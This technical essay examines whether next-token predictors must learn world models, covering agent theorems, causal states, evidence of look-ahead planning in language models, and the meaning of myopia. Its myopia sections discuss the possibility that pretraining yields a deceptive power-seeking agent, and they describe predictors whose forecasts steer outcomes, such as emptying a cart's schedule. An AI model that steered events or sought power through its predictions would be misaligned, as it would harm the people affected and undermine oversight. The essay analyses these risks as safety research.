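Log loss also doesn't fit the formal definition of a goal, which is an event that either happens or doesn't. Log loss is a running total of penalties, so there is no highest achievable probability of success from which to calculate regret as the theorems define it. It is more like the rewards in reinforcement learning, and Harwood and colleagues have calculated how much can be learned about an environment from the policy of an agent that maximises a single reward.

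Harwood and colleagues begin with complete ignorance about an environment with n states and m actions. A deterministic policy without memory picks one action in each state, so there are mⁿ such policies. For any given reward, almost every possible environment has exactly one optimal policy, and each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. To show that the shares are equal, Harwood and colleagues take two policies and, wherever the policies choose different actions, swap the effects of those actions. The swap turns every environment in which one policy is optimal into an environment in which the other is. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possibilities to one of mⁿ equal shares, which is n log₂ m bits of information.

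The random environment in the experiment by Richens and colleagues has 20 states and 5 actions, so there are 5²⁰ possible policies, or about 95 trillion. Knowing the optimal one gives 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46.4 bits of information. A full description of the environment requires 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 independent probabilities, so this is about 0.02 bits per probability.

The figure is the same for any reward that is not identical in every state, whether the agent discounts future rewards, adds them up over a fixed period or averages them over time.

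The result covers only rewards that depend on the state alone, so it does not strictly cover log loss, which depends on the forecast. Harwood and colleagues leave rewards that depend on actions to future work, along with policies that are random, have memory or are suboptimal. Their calculation also assumes that actions affect the state. If nothing the model did could change the text, a reward on states alone would make all policies equally good, and nothing could be learned from an optimal policy.

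In one respect, the comparison underestimates log loss. An agent with five actions can give only five different answers in each state, but a forecast can be any number between 0 and 1. In Nayebi's lottery test, an outsider needs a series of choices, at different chances λ of winning the lottery, to work out an agent's probability for an event. A forecast of 0.8 answers the whole series at once: bet if λ is below 0.8, and otherwise enter the lottery. In fact, the log loss of a yes-or-no forecast equals a weighted total of the losses from all these choices:

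−ln q = ∫ (1 − λ) · 1/(λ(1 − λ)) dλ, with λ running from q to 1.

Here q is the probability forecast for an event that then happened. For each λ above q, the forecaster would have chosen the lottery, which wins with probability λ, over what turned out to be a sure win. The resulting loss is 1 − λ, and it is weighted by 1/(λ(1 − λ)).

A single objective can therefore require a lot of information if the answers are fine-grained enough. But the information log loss requires is about how often each token follows a given context in the record. For the cart logs, this includes p_R. Accurate forecasts are enough to establish that, without any theorem about agents.

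### A weaker notion of model

The theorem of Virgo and colleagues doesn't require a system to have a range of goals or to influence its environment, so a predictor may meet its conditions more easily. The theorem describes a system by its internal state, a rule for what it outputs in that state, and a rule for how the state changes when a sensor reading arrives. An observer decides which combinations of system state and environment state count as success. The system is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of successful combinations that the system and environment together never leave once they are in it.

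The observer can then interpret each of the system's internal states as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with that internal state in the set. When a reading arrives, the new belief has to include every environment state that the old belief and the reading still allow. It always does, because the combined system never leaves the set.

A next-token predictor fits these definitions well. It gives a forecast, receives the actual token and updates its internal state. The environment can be a finished cart log that plays in a loop, with the current place in the log as its state. The theorem covers only deterministic systems, and a finished log meets this requirement because it always continues the same way. The definitions also allow environments that the system's outputs don't affect, such as a recording.

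Suppose a model succeeds if it gives at least 0.1 probability to the token that comes next. A model that always gives each of the eight tokens a probability of 1/8 then always succeeds. It needs only one internal state, and the belief attributed to it is trivial and never changes. Virgo and colleagues discuss a similar case, a doorstop, which holds a door open just by being there. They contrast the doorstop, whose attributed beliefs also never change, with a detective, whose beliefs change with each new clue.

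The beliefs are less trivial under a stricter standard that requires the forecast to give the next token a probability above one half. Only one token can have a probability that high, so every place in the log that the observer pairs with a given internal state must have the same next token. The system's beliefs must therefore change as the log proceeds. But a model that has memorised the log meets this standard without any general information about carts. An accurate forecaster of new logs fails it, because one in five presses of R leaves the cart where it was, and the forecaster gives that outcome a probability of only 0.2.

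Extending the theorem to predictors also doesn't show that a predictor has learned any dynamics, because the observer supplies them. The proof starts with the environment's true dynamics and shows that the system's states are consistent with beliefs about an environment with those dynamics. Virgo and colleagues say that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system. In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, by contrast, the observer starts without the transition probabilities and computes them from the agent's choices. Saying that a predictor has a model in Virgo and colleagues' weaker sense therefore adds little to saying that it meets the observer's chosen standard of prediction.

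### An environment that answers

If the engineer connects the log model to the motors, emitting R causes a real press. The engineer stops the model after each action token, lets the cart move, and inserts the sensor's reading as the next position token. The cart's position is now the state, and the prompt contains the goal. The transition function includes p_R and p_L, so a world model recovered from the system's choices would contain real information about the cart. The engineer has to interrupt the model after each press, because if the model writes the position tokens itself, the environment is again only text.

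Whether this environment meets the theorems' assumptions depends on what responds to the model. The cart can return to any position, but a computer terminal may be unable to return to its earlier state after a command deletes the only copy of a file. A user remembers earlier messages and may lose patience, so the same message can have a different effect the second time. The model also learns about the state only through text, which may leave much of it out. The extensions by Cifuentes and Nayebi allow for hidden states and for the randomness from sampling tokens. An engineer can also remove that randomness by always taking the most probable token.

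*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of theorem to agents that follow instructions in ordinary language. Its setting is a robot arm at a table of blocks. The robot's actions are whole manoeuvres, such as picking up the orange block. Each manoeuvre has an **intent**, which specifies what should happen when the robot performs it from a given state. The intent is satisfied if the result is close enough to that specification. An **affordance** is a combination of state and manoeuvre for which the intent is satisfied. For example, picking up a block is an affordance when the gripper is beside the block, but not when the gripper is across the room.

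Khetarpal and colleagues prove that an agent that achieves a set of such intents must have a partial world model, which predicts the results of the manoeuvres the situation affords. This is more realistic than requiring a full transition function, because no robot needs accurate predictions about manoeuvres it will never have reason to try. But the proof still applies only to agents that achieve the intents. In the experiments, they use language models to predict the results of manoeuvres and to filter out those unlikely to work, while a search procedure uses these predictions to choose what the robot does. They don't use the language model's own success as an agent to infer that it has a world model.

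One test by Khetarpal and colleagues also shows that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee competence. The task was to stack three blocks. The search procedure used the simulator itself as a perfect world model, but could do only a limited amount of searching. The test varied how accurately the system identified the manoeuvres that would work. When it identified them wrongly, the search failed badly, even though it predicted their results correctly. Similarly, a model that can forecast exactly what each press does to the cart may still choose its presses badly.

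We still have to show that a base model is competent across goals. Putting a goal in the prompt changes which continuations are probable, but the probable continuations may not be good ways of reaching that goal. The diagnostic goals are also unusual. For example, a warehouse log is unlikely to contain an instruction telling a controller to press R and then, in ten tries, reach position 1 at most seven times. If the logs contain no such instructions, a low log loss on them doesn't guarantee anything about how the model responds to one.

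### Goals in the training text

One could reply that training already supplies the variety of goals. People write recipes, repair manuals and chess commentaries to get something done, and a model that predicts this text has to handle a huge range of purposes. Richens and colleagues suggest a related explanation for the unexpected abilities of large models. They argue that an agent must learn an implicit world model to minimise regret across a variety of training tasks, and that this world model could then support tasks the agent was never trained on.

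However, their argument depends on minimising regret, and a pure predictor minimises log loss. The goals are present in its data, but its training doesn't require it to achieve them. Khetarpal and colleagues note that language modelling can be seen as imitation learning. A system trained this way learns to reproduce what demonstrators did, including their mistakes.

Two hypothetical archives of logs illustrate the difference this makes. Both contain the proof's ten-try goals for a worn cart with p_R = 0.7.

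In one archive, expert controllers chose the first press, and the logs record only the goal and that press. An ideal predictor of these logs forecasts L for every threshold up to 6 and R from 7 upwards. An outsider who queries it therefore finds the same switch point as with the experts and estimates p_R at 0.65. The logs contain no record of the cart moving, so all of the predictor's information about the motor came from the experts' choices.

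In the other archive, the controllers chose the first press by coin toss, but the logs record every later press and position. An ideal predictor gives each opening press a probability of one half, so its choices carry no information about the motor and its regret reaches 1/2, where the guarantee from Cifuentes no longer applies. Yet after "0, R" it gives "1" a probability of 0.7, which is an accurate entry of the transition function that the theorems about agents would not recover.

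The reply is partly right. Text by people with varied goals can give a predictor a world model that its choices reveal, if the writers were competent and the text records both their goals and what they did. The predictor then has low regret because it imitates writers who had low regret. A predictor trained on the coin-tossers' archive, which contains the same goals, achieves the lowest possible log loss, but its choices are no better than chance.

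Even when the writers are experts, a low average log loss is weak evidence that the predictor has copied the choices that matter. Suppose each log has 200 tokens, one of which is the expert's opening press. A model might predict every other token as well as possible but give the correct opening press a probability of 0.5 instead of 1. This adds 0.69 to the loss on that token but only 0.0035 to the average loss per token. The model's opening presses are then coin tosses, so we can learn nothing about p_R from them. Further training would reward the model for correcting this, but no more than for any other improvement of 0.0035, such as better predicting how the operators abbreviate the goals.

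## Are predictors exempt because they are trained one step at a time?

In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that agents with purely immediate goals need no world model. This does not exempt base models, even though log loss scores them one token at a time. The theorem depends on the agent revealing only a choice, whereas a predictor has to output a probability.

### What the theorem on one-step goals proves

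The theorem covers goals that depend only on the next state, such as "be at position 1 or 2 after this press". Richens and colleagues call an agent **myopic** if it is optimal for every goal of this kind, even if it does badly on longer ones. They prove that such an agent's policy places no limit on any single transition probability, which could still be anything from 0 to 1.

Every one-step goal specifies a set of acceptable next states, and the best action is the one most likely to reach that set. A table of the best action for each starting state and each set is therefore enough to build an optimal myopic agent. For the cart, there are five starting positions and 32 possible sets of positions, so the table has 160 entries, each either L or R.

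Richens and colleagues then consider an environment in which all actions have the same effects. No action is better than any other there, so every possible table is a correct table of best actions, whatever the probabilities of those effects are. Knowing the table therefore doesn't rule out any values of those probabilities.

Nayebi assumes away environments where the buttons make no difference, but a less extreme example works almost as well. Suppose the worn cart, with p_R at 0.7, develops a fault. On 99% of presses it jumps to one of the five positions at random, whichever button the controller pressed, and on the other 1% it responds as before. The random jumps favor neither button, so the better press for any given goal stays the same. The same table is therefore optimal for both carts, although P(1 | 0, R) is 0.7 for the worn cart and 0.205 for the faulty one.

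The ten-try goals would distinguish the two carts, because an optimal controller would switch at a threshold of 7 on one and 2 on the other. Those goals compare the success rate of a press with a threshold the outsider has chosen, so the switching point gives an estimate of that rate. One-step goals only compare the presses with each other. With one try instead of ten, the controller's choice shows only whether the probability is above or below one half. Nayebi notes that a single try doesn't require accurate world modelling, and connects this with the weakness of the good regulator theorem, since a constant policy can be good enough for immediate control.

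### Choosing and forecasting

The table compares an agent that bets according to its estimate with a predictor that outputs the estimate. There is a single bet, on whether pressing R at the centre of the worn cart's track will move the cart to position 1. The true probability of that move is 0.7.

| Estimate | Bet | Regret of the bet | Average log loss of the forecast | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
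| 0.30 | Against | 0.57 | 0.950 | 0.339 |
| 0.51 | For | 0 | 0.685 | 0.074 |
| 0.60 | For | 0 | 0.632 | 0.022 |
| 0.70 | For | 0 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.99 | For | 0 | 1.389 | 0.778 |

The agent makes the same optimal bet at 0.51, 0.7 and 0.99, but any error in the predictor's forecast raises its average loss. A forecast of 0.51 adds 0.074 nats per press (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms), and a forecast of 0.99 adds ten times as much.

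Because only the true probability minimises its expected value, statisticians call log loss **strictly proper**. A score that counts correct guesses is not. For a true probability p and a forecast q, the excess log loss is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≥ 2(p − q)².

The inequality is Pinsker's, a standard result. It implies that a predictor with an excess loss of ε on this forecast has an error of at most √(ε/2). An excess loss of 0.074 limits the error to 0.19, almost exactly the error of the 0.51 forecast. The theorem about agents guarantees an error of at most 0.145 for this transition if the agent is perfect on goals up to depth 21. The same bound holds for a predictor whose excess loss on this one-step forecast is below 0.042.

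The exemption for myopic agents therefore doesn't extend to predictors. If a predictor has to state a probability, even a single step requires the probability to be accurate. What we can infer from that probability about the world, and not just about the record, depends on how the record was produced.

How much an outsider can learn from a predictor also depends on which outputs they see. Someone who sees only the most probable token sees the same token whether its predicted probability is 0.51 or 0.7, and learns as little as they would from a myopic agent. To recover the probability, they need to see the predictor's probabilities or many random samples.

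### Three meanings of "myopic"

People who call next-token prediction myopic may have any of three properties in mind:

- **One-step goals:** the next state alone decides whether the agent succeeds. This is the sense in the theorem.
- **No credit for influence:** training never rewards an output for its effect on later text.
- **No look-ahead:** the system computes nothing about later tokens when it produces the next one.

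During pretraining, every token comes from the record, whatever the model predicts. The model's outputs never become its inputs, so it can't lower its loss by predicting tokens that would make the rest of the record easier to predict. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a blog post by janus (2023), calls this property consequence-blindness.

A model trained one step at a time may still look ahead, because the best forecast of one token can depend on what comes after it. Whether "a" or "an" follows "Someone who handles financial records is" depends on the word after the article, which is probably "accountant". The same can be true of the cart logs, since an accurate forecast of an expert's opening press for a ten-try goal has to reflect which half of the goal is more likely over the ten later tries.

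Look-ahead can also come from the network's design. Most language models are transformers, in which the computation at each position can use the stored results of earlier positions through a mechanism called attention. When training reduces the loss on a later token, it also adjusts the earlier computations that contributed to that prediction.

Caspar Oesterheld, commenting on janus's post, describes a toy model that shows how this can happen without any credit for influence. In the model, two forecasters share a part that processes the input. The first predicts the next item, and the second predicts the item after that, also using the recorded next item as input. Training adjusts the shared part to help both forecasters, so if capacity is limited, the model may give up some accuracy on the next item to do better on the later one. But the second forecaster never receives the first one's forecast,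 so training doesn't push that forecast towards making the later item easier to predict.

### Evidence of look-ahead

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested two explanations for why a transformer's earlier computations help with later tokens. In **pre-caching**, the model computes something because it will help with later tokens, even though it is useless for the next one. In **breadcrumbs**, whatever helps with the next token also happens to help with later ones. To distinguish the two, the researchers trained some models normally and others with losses on later tokens blocked from adjusting earlier computations.

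One task made pre-caching valuable. The target was usually the current number, but 30% of the time it was a sum of sines of the ten previous numbers. The normally trained model computed each sine as soon as the number arrived, before it was needed. Its loss was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the blocked model and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero.

The difference was much smaller on ordinary text. A 124-million-parameter model with the architecture of GPT-2 had a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with the block. A model that couldn't use earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33, so breadcrumbs provided most of the benefit of context. Wu and colleagues found that pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. janus reports a similar trend from informal experiments but gives no figures.

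Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a larger effect in tiny models trained on children's stories, where the block raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29. Wu and colleagues used different models and texts, so the gaps aren't directly comparable. Simple grammar didn't need pre-caching, since parts of speech were about as easy to read from the blocked models' activations as from those of the normal models.

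Rofin and colleagues also identify circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so it may perform a computation that is useful at one position at others where it doesn't help predict the next token. They examined a network trained on transcripts of Othello games. Some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next, so an ideal next-move predictor could ignore them. The network still represented those squares, though less accurately than the others. These representations came from pre-caching and circuit sharing, with no detectable contribution from the training signal for the immediate next move. One-step training can therefore produce a fuller representation of the current state than the next step requires.

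A model can have information about later tokens without planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) points out that future tokens could be read from the activations of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, though it has nothing to plan. The paper defines a representation of a future word as a plan only if it causes the model to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit it.

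By this standard, they found simple planning in Qwen-3, a family of open models. The 14-billion-parameter version usually wrote "an" when the upcoming noun required it, while the smallest versions always wrote "a". Features for "accountant" were active in the larger model before it wrote the article, and switching them off made "an" less likely. Mid-sized models often got the article wrong, but amplifying the same kind of feature fivefold made them much more likely to get it right.

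Rhyme requires looking further ahead. As Hanna and Ameisen recount, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned the rhyme "rabbit" after a line ending in "grab it". Altering the model's representation of "rabbit" changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. This is strong causal evidence of planning, but it doesn't show that next-token prediction alone would have produced it, because the model had also had post-training, which can reward whole answers. Hanna and Ameisen found little planning of this kind in the Qwen-3 models, even though they had post-training too. The larger ones rhymed more than half of their couplets correctly, and the models often identified the rhyme early, but they seldom shaped the line to lead up to it.

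Two other papers from 2026 differ on how common such planning is. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in three model families, and more easily in larger models. But when they replaced those activations, only Gemma-3-27B showed a substantial effect. The other models relied on the original rhyme word throughout. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and shows that adding a chosen direction to the activations changes both the rhyme and the words before it. The difference in methods may explain some of the disagreement, since a model can respond to a plan that researchers insert without relying on one of its own.

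The most relevant evidence about pure predictors comes from models trained only on next-token loss. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained such models to find paths, and their internal computations contained considerable information about tokens well beyond the next one. On strings from a formal grammar, the information was mostly about the next few tokens. These are correlations, so they don't establish planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense. But together with the blocking experiments, they show that a model can look ahead even though its training doesn't reward it for influence.

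### What a myopic objective would guarantee

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, propose using language models as predictors of the world, partly because they expect predictors to be safer than agents. Their proposal assumes a myopic predictor, which makes each output the best available prediction and never chooses early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. Such a predictor may still look any number of steps ahead when making a prediction.

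Hubinger and colleagues argue that if the assumption holds, the predictor will never do something like turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, unless it is predicting an agent that would do this. Myopia limits why the predictor produces an output, but not what the output contains. An accurate forecast of a power-seeking agent's next action is a power-seeking action, and it can have the same effects if someone carries it out. Hubinger and colleagues therefore consider it highly unsafe to ask a predictive model to predict itself or another AI system, and suggest predicting people instead.

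A myopic objective doesn't guarantee a myopic model. According to Hubinger and colleagues, pretraining might produce several things, including a collection of rules of thumb, an agent that maximises its long-run predictive accuracy, or a deceptive agent seeking power. Training loss can't reliably distinguish these, because a model's predictions can't change text that has already been recorded. A model that would use its predictions to influence events if it could may make the same forecasts on that text as one that never would.

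Hubinger and colleagues reply that prediction is a simple objective, so it is easier to train a model that actually pursues it than one that pursues any alternative they know of. janus also thinks predictive training is relatively likely to produce such a model, though not guaranteed to, and adds that ignoring consequences doesn't by itself restrict a model's behaviour. For example, the model could still seek power as an end in itself.

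### Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast can influence events once people act on it. Suppose a screen in the warehouse shows the model's probability that the cart will stand idle for the next hour. In the old logs, the cart was idle half the time. The staff ignore the screen when it shows 0.9 or less. When it shows more, they send the work elsewhere, and the cart stands idle 99% of the time.

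Either forecast, 0.5 or 0.99, is now accurate once the screen shows it. But the average log loss is 0.056 for 0.99 and 0.693 for 0.5, so a system rewarded for accuracy on live forecasts would do better by forecasting 0.99 and thereby emptying the cart's schedule.

The old logs predate the screen, so training on them doesn't create this incentive. A forecast of 0.99 would have an average loss of 2.31 on those logs, and 0.5 is the best forecast. This is why janus thinks consequence-blind training avoids self-fulfilling prophecies. But such training can also make forecasts wrong. If the staff responded to a forecast of 0.5 by finding more work for the cart, training on the old logs wouldn't have taught the model to account for that.

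The protection weakens when the model's outputs affect its later training data. Suppose the engineer retrains the model each month on the latest logs, and one month a fault makes it forecast 0.95. The staff send the work elsewhere, the new logs show the cart idle 99% of the time, and retraining moves the forecast to 0.99, where it stays. No step of this training rewarded the model for steering. But if the engineer runs several versions and keeps the one with the lowest live loss, that selection favours a version that forecasts 0.99.

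janus raises the same concern about training language models on text that language models wrote. One commenter objected that the model that wrote the text and the model learning from it are distinct, so nothing is predicting itself. The same commenter suggested how the problem might still arise, which is that the easiest way to predict a near-copy of oneself may be to consult one's own state. In that case, the model's forecast and the text it is forecasting have a common cause, and the model can no longer treat the text as independent of its own behaviour.

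Reinforcement learning removes the protection more directly. Another commenter on janus's post gives the example of o1, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning on its chains of reasoning. Each token o1 generates becomes input for later tokens, and the reward depends on the outcome. This training rewards the model for influencing later text, so the model is no longer a pure predictor.

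## Do other theorems require a good predictor to model what produced its data?

Some theorems assume only accurate forecasts, so they can apply to a pure predictor even though it has no goals. They imply that the predictor must model the process that generated its data. How much this model reveals about the effects of actions depends on whether the predictor stays accurate when someone interferes with that process.

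### Causal states

Computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of statistical physics, deals with processes that emit one symbol after another. It describes what an observer must remember about past symbols to predict future ones as well as possible. According to Shalizi and Crutchfield's *Computational Mechanics* (1999), the observer must remember which **causal state** the history of past symbols belongs to. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) gives two simple examples. A biased coin has one causal state because past tosses don't affect future ones. A process that alternates between 0 and 1 has two, one for histories ending in 0 and one for histories ending in 1.

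Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that if a predictor is as accurate as possible about futures of every length, it never treats histories from different causal states alike, except perhaps for a set of histories with probability zero. Histories from different causal states have different correct forecasts. A predictor that treated two of them alike would have to give one forecast for both, and the best single forecast is an average of the two correct ones. That forecast is more uncertain than the correct ones are on average, so the predictor would lose accuracy.

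An optimal predictor must distinguish at least the causal states, but it may also remember details that have no bearing on the future. The causal states are the unique smallest set of states that predicts optimally. The argument resembles Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem, with the range of possible futures in place of his range of later problems.

The current causal state and the next symbol together determine the next causal state. Shalizi and Crutchfield call the causal states and their transition probabilities the process's **ε-machine**.

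### The even process

Suppose a machine repeatedly tosses a fair coin and writes 0 for tails and 11 for heads. Its record might begin 0110011110. Every complete run of 1s has an even length, so mathematicians call this the even process. It has two causal states, one between tosses, when the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and one halfway through a pair of 1s, when the next symbol is certain to be 1. An observer can tell which state the machine is in by checking whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd.

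Each toss produces one or two symbols, or 1.5 on average, so two-thirds of the symbols come straight after a toss. An optimal predictor has a log loss of 1 bit on those symbols and zero on the rest, so its average loss is 0.667 bits per symbol, as in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*. Two-thirds of all symbols are 1s, so a predictor that ignores history does best by always giving 1 a probability of 2/3, for an average loss of 0.918 bits per symbol.

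| What the predictor uses | Average loss in bits per symbol |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.918 |
| The last symbol | 0.874 |
| The last two symbols | 0.792 |
| The last three symbols | 0.770 |
| The last ten symbols | 0.675 |
| Whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd | 0.667 |

No fixed number of recent symbols is enough for optimal prediction, because a long run of 1s can fill the window and hide where the run began. But a predictor that uses the last ten symbols does only 0.008 bits per symbol worse than the optimum. After ten 1s in a row, it gives 0 a probability of 1/3, when the correct probability is either 1/2 or zero. The average loss is small because this happens, on average, once in every 32 symbols. The theorem concerns optimal predictors, and a nearly optimal one can fail to track a distinction that seldom affects prediction.

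Even an optimal predictor need not represent the machine itself. If the machine had two fair coins and used them alternately, its record would have the same statistics and the same two causal states. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) gives the historical example of Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy, which accurately predicted what observers on Earth would see but implied that the Moon was sometimes twice as close as at other times.

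Shalizi and Crutchfield use "causal" in a very weak sense, in which one kind of event causes another if the second regularly follows the first. An ε-machine gives the probability that a 1 will follow a 0, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone replaced the coin.

### What next-token training guarantees

Causal states are defined by the probabilities of whole futures. An exact next-token predictor determines these probabilities even though log loss scores one token at a time, because the probability of any continuation is the product of the next-token probabilities along it. Anyone who can query the predictor can calculate the probability of any future after any history, and sort histories with the same probabilities into causal states. An exact next-token predictor therefore contains the ε-machine of its record, in the same sense that a competent policy contains a world model.

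Small errors accumulate over long continuations. If a predictor's average excess loss is ε nats per token, Pinsker's inequality limits its average error in the probability of any event in the next T tokens to √(εT/2). For the predictor that uses the last ten symbols of the even process, ε is about 0.0055 nats. Over the next 100 symbols, the bound is 0.52, which allows large errors. If this predictor generated its own sequence, it would sometimes produce an odd run of 1s, which the even process never does.

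Where a network stores this information is a separate question. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* describes a process that generates symbols in groups of three. The first two are coin tosses, and the third is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Suppose a predictor knows where each group starts. After the first toss, the correct forecast for the next symbol is an equal chance of 0 or 1, whether the first toss was 0 or 1. But the two histories belong to different causal states, because the first toss affects the third symbol.

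A recurrent neural network reads one symbol at a time and carries forward a single internal state. It cannot go back to earlier symbols, so it must store the first toss when it reads it. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) concludes from an earlier theorem in computational mechanics that, in general, a recurrent network's state must hold everything in the past that is relevant to the entire future if the network is to predict the next token as well as possible.

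A transformer doesn't have to do this, because attention lets it look up the first toss when it predicts the third symbol. The 2024 paper calls the implication for transformers "much less obvious". Its hypothesis, to be tested on trained networks, is that the information must be present across the layers at each position.

A **belief state** is a summary of the history that is sufficient for predicting the whole future. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that, for some records, the vector a next-token transformer passes to its output layer need not be a belief state. In the three-symbol process, for example, this vector could be the same after a first toss of 0 or 1 without making any forecast worse, as long as the model could still look up the toss later.

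A second theorem in the paper shows that training a model to predict several tokens at once doesn't guarantee a belief state either. However many tokens the model predicts, an early token might matter only for tokens beyond those.

### Adding a condition on the next hidden vector

Teoh and colleagues obtain a guarantee by adding a second training objective. While the transformer learns to predict tokens, a small network learns to predict the transformer's next final-layer vector from its current one and the next token. Their theorem has two conditions:

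- **Next-token consistency:** the current vector gives the correct probabilities for the next token.
- **Transition consistency:** the current vector and the next token are enough to predict the next vector as well as the full history would.

If both conditions hold exactly, the vector is a belief state. The proof works backwards from the end of the sequence. The vector just before the last token is sufficient to predict the rest of the sequence, because it gives the correct probabilities for the only token left. Each earlier vector gives the correct probability of each possible next token, and the next vector for each of those tokens. If those next vectors are sufficient, the earlier vector is too, because it determines the probabilities of the whole remaining sequence.

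In the three-symbol process, this rules out using the same vector after both results of the first toss. If the vectors were the same and the second toss were 0, the small network would receive identical inputs in both cases but would have to predict vectors that lead to different forecasts for the third symbol. Next-token consistency is also needed, because a model could satisfy transition consistency alone by producing the same vector everywhere.

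The theorem guarantees that the vector holds enough information, but not that it holds as little as possible, so a vector that encoded the entire history would also count as a belief state. The guarantee depends on the added objective, which ordinary pretraining doesn't include, so the theorem doesn't apply to base models in general.

Teoh and colleagues use "world model" to mean compact vectors with a consistent rule for updating them. They call the next token an "action", but in the cart logs the next token can be a press or a sensor reading. The rule describes how the model's memory changes after it reads a token, not how the cart moves after a press.

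### Modelling the agent and environment together

A cart log records an interaction between a controller and a cart. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) applies causal states to each side of such an interaction and to the whole.

| Kind of model | What it predicts | Question about the cart |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Observations, for any series of actions | Where will the cart go if someone presses R three times? |
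| Agent | Actions, for any series of observations | What will the controller press if the cart fails to move? |
| Joint | Actions and observations as they occur together | What comes next in the log? |

A next-token predictor trained on the logs learns a joint model. Baltieri and colleagues prove that a joint model determines how the environment responds to the actions that the recorded agent might take. For a history h, an action a and an observation o, the response is

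P(o | a, h) = P(a, o | h) / P(a | h).

If the log model predicts R with probability 0.9 at the centre and "R, 1" with probability 0.72, the chance that R moves the cart is 0.72/0.9 = 0.8. But if no logged controller ever pressed L at position 2, both probabilities for that press are zero and the ratio is undefined. Baltieri and colleagues assign such actions a special failure symbol. A real log model would still give some forecast after "2, L", but that forecast would not affect its log loss on the records.

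Rare actions cause a milder version of the same problem. If controllers pressed L at position 2 only once in every 10,000 presses, the correct forecast for that case would be well defined, but a bad one would barely raise the average loss.

An agent's habits can also simplify what a predictor has to remember. In an example from Baltieri and colleagues, the environment has a hidden state of 0 or 1. One action resets the state at random, and the other holds it fixed. After either action, a noisy sensor reports the state. If the sensor is right 80% of the time, a reading of 1 after a reset gives state 1 a probability of 0.8. If the agent then holds the state, a second reading of 1 raises the probability to 0.94, and a third raises it to 0.985. An environment model has to allow for holds of any length, so it needs infinitely many causal states.

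The controller in the example always resets after one or two holds, so the joint process needs only five causal states. An optimal predictor of the controller's logs could use just those five, and would not need to represent what the sensor readings imply after ten holds. Baltieri and colleagues warn that a compact representation learned from such data may describe how the agent and environment actually interacted without covering what else the agent could have done.

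This also affects how far Nayebi's theorem for hidden states can apply to a predictor. The agent's bet on each fixed series of actions is a separate report that doesn't affect the environment, so a pure predictor could make it. But the predictor's forecasts would have to be accurate for those actions even where no recorded agent would have taken them.

### Predictors that stay accurate under intervention

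Richens and Everitt's theorem applies more directly to predictors. It represents the process behind the data as a causal Bayesian network, which consists of variables, arrows from causes to their direct effects, and the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes.

An intervention changes a variable from outside. The theorem uses interventions that fix a variable at one value or change its value by a rule that ignores other variables, such as flipping yes to no. It also uses mixtures, which apply one of several interventions at random with known probabilities. The decision-maker knows which intervention or mixture applies, may see some of the variables, and makes a single decision without retraining. Regret in this theorem is the difference in expected utility between the best policy and the decision-maker's policy, not a fraction.

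Richens and Everitt restrict their theorem to **unmediated** tasks, in which the decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine its utility. They name classification and regression as examples, and allow the utility to be a standard loss function. The theorem therefore covers pure prediction, since a forecast doesn't change recorded text, but not standard reinforcement learning problems, where actions change the state. Ceriscioli and Mohan later proved a similar result for agents whose actions affect their environment, in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025).

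The theorem assumes that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves. For almost all such tasks, if the decision-maker is optimal under every mixture of these interventions, its decisions determine the arrows and probabilities of the causal network for everything that influences the utility, even variables the decision-maker never sees. The exceptions require finely tuned probabilities. If the decision-maker has some regret, its decisions determine an approximate network. The errors grow in proportion to the regret when it is small, and weak causal links may be impossible to detect.

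The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives an intuitive explanation that starts from the utility. An agent can cope with changes to the utility's direct causes only if it knows how they affect the utility. To cope with changes further back, it must also know what affects those causes, and so on through the network.

Suppose the cart's battery is flat on 20% of mornings. A warning light is on for 90% of those mornings and 10% of the others. When the light is on, the battery is therefore flat 69% of the time. A flat battery might turn on the light, or the light might sometimes stay on overnight and drain the battery. Both explanations can fit the records exactly, so a predictor trained on them would make the same forecasts in either case.

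The explanations imply different chances of a flat battery if someone tapes the light's switch in the "on" position. The chance is still 20% if the battery controls the light, but rises to 69% if the light drains the battery. A predictor that remains accurate when given information about the tape must distinguish the two explanations.

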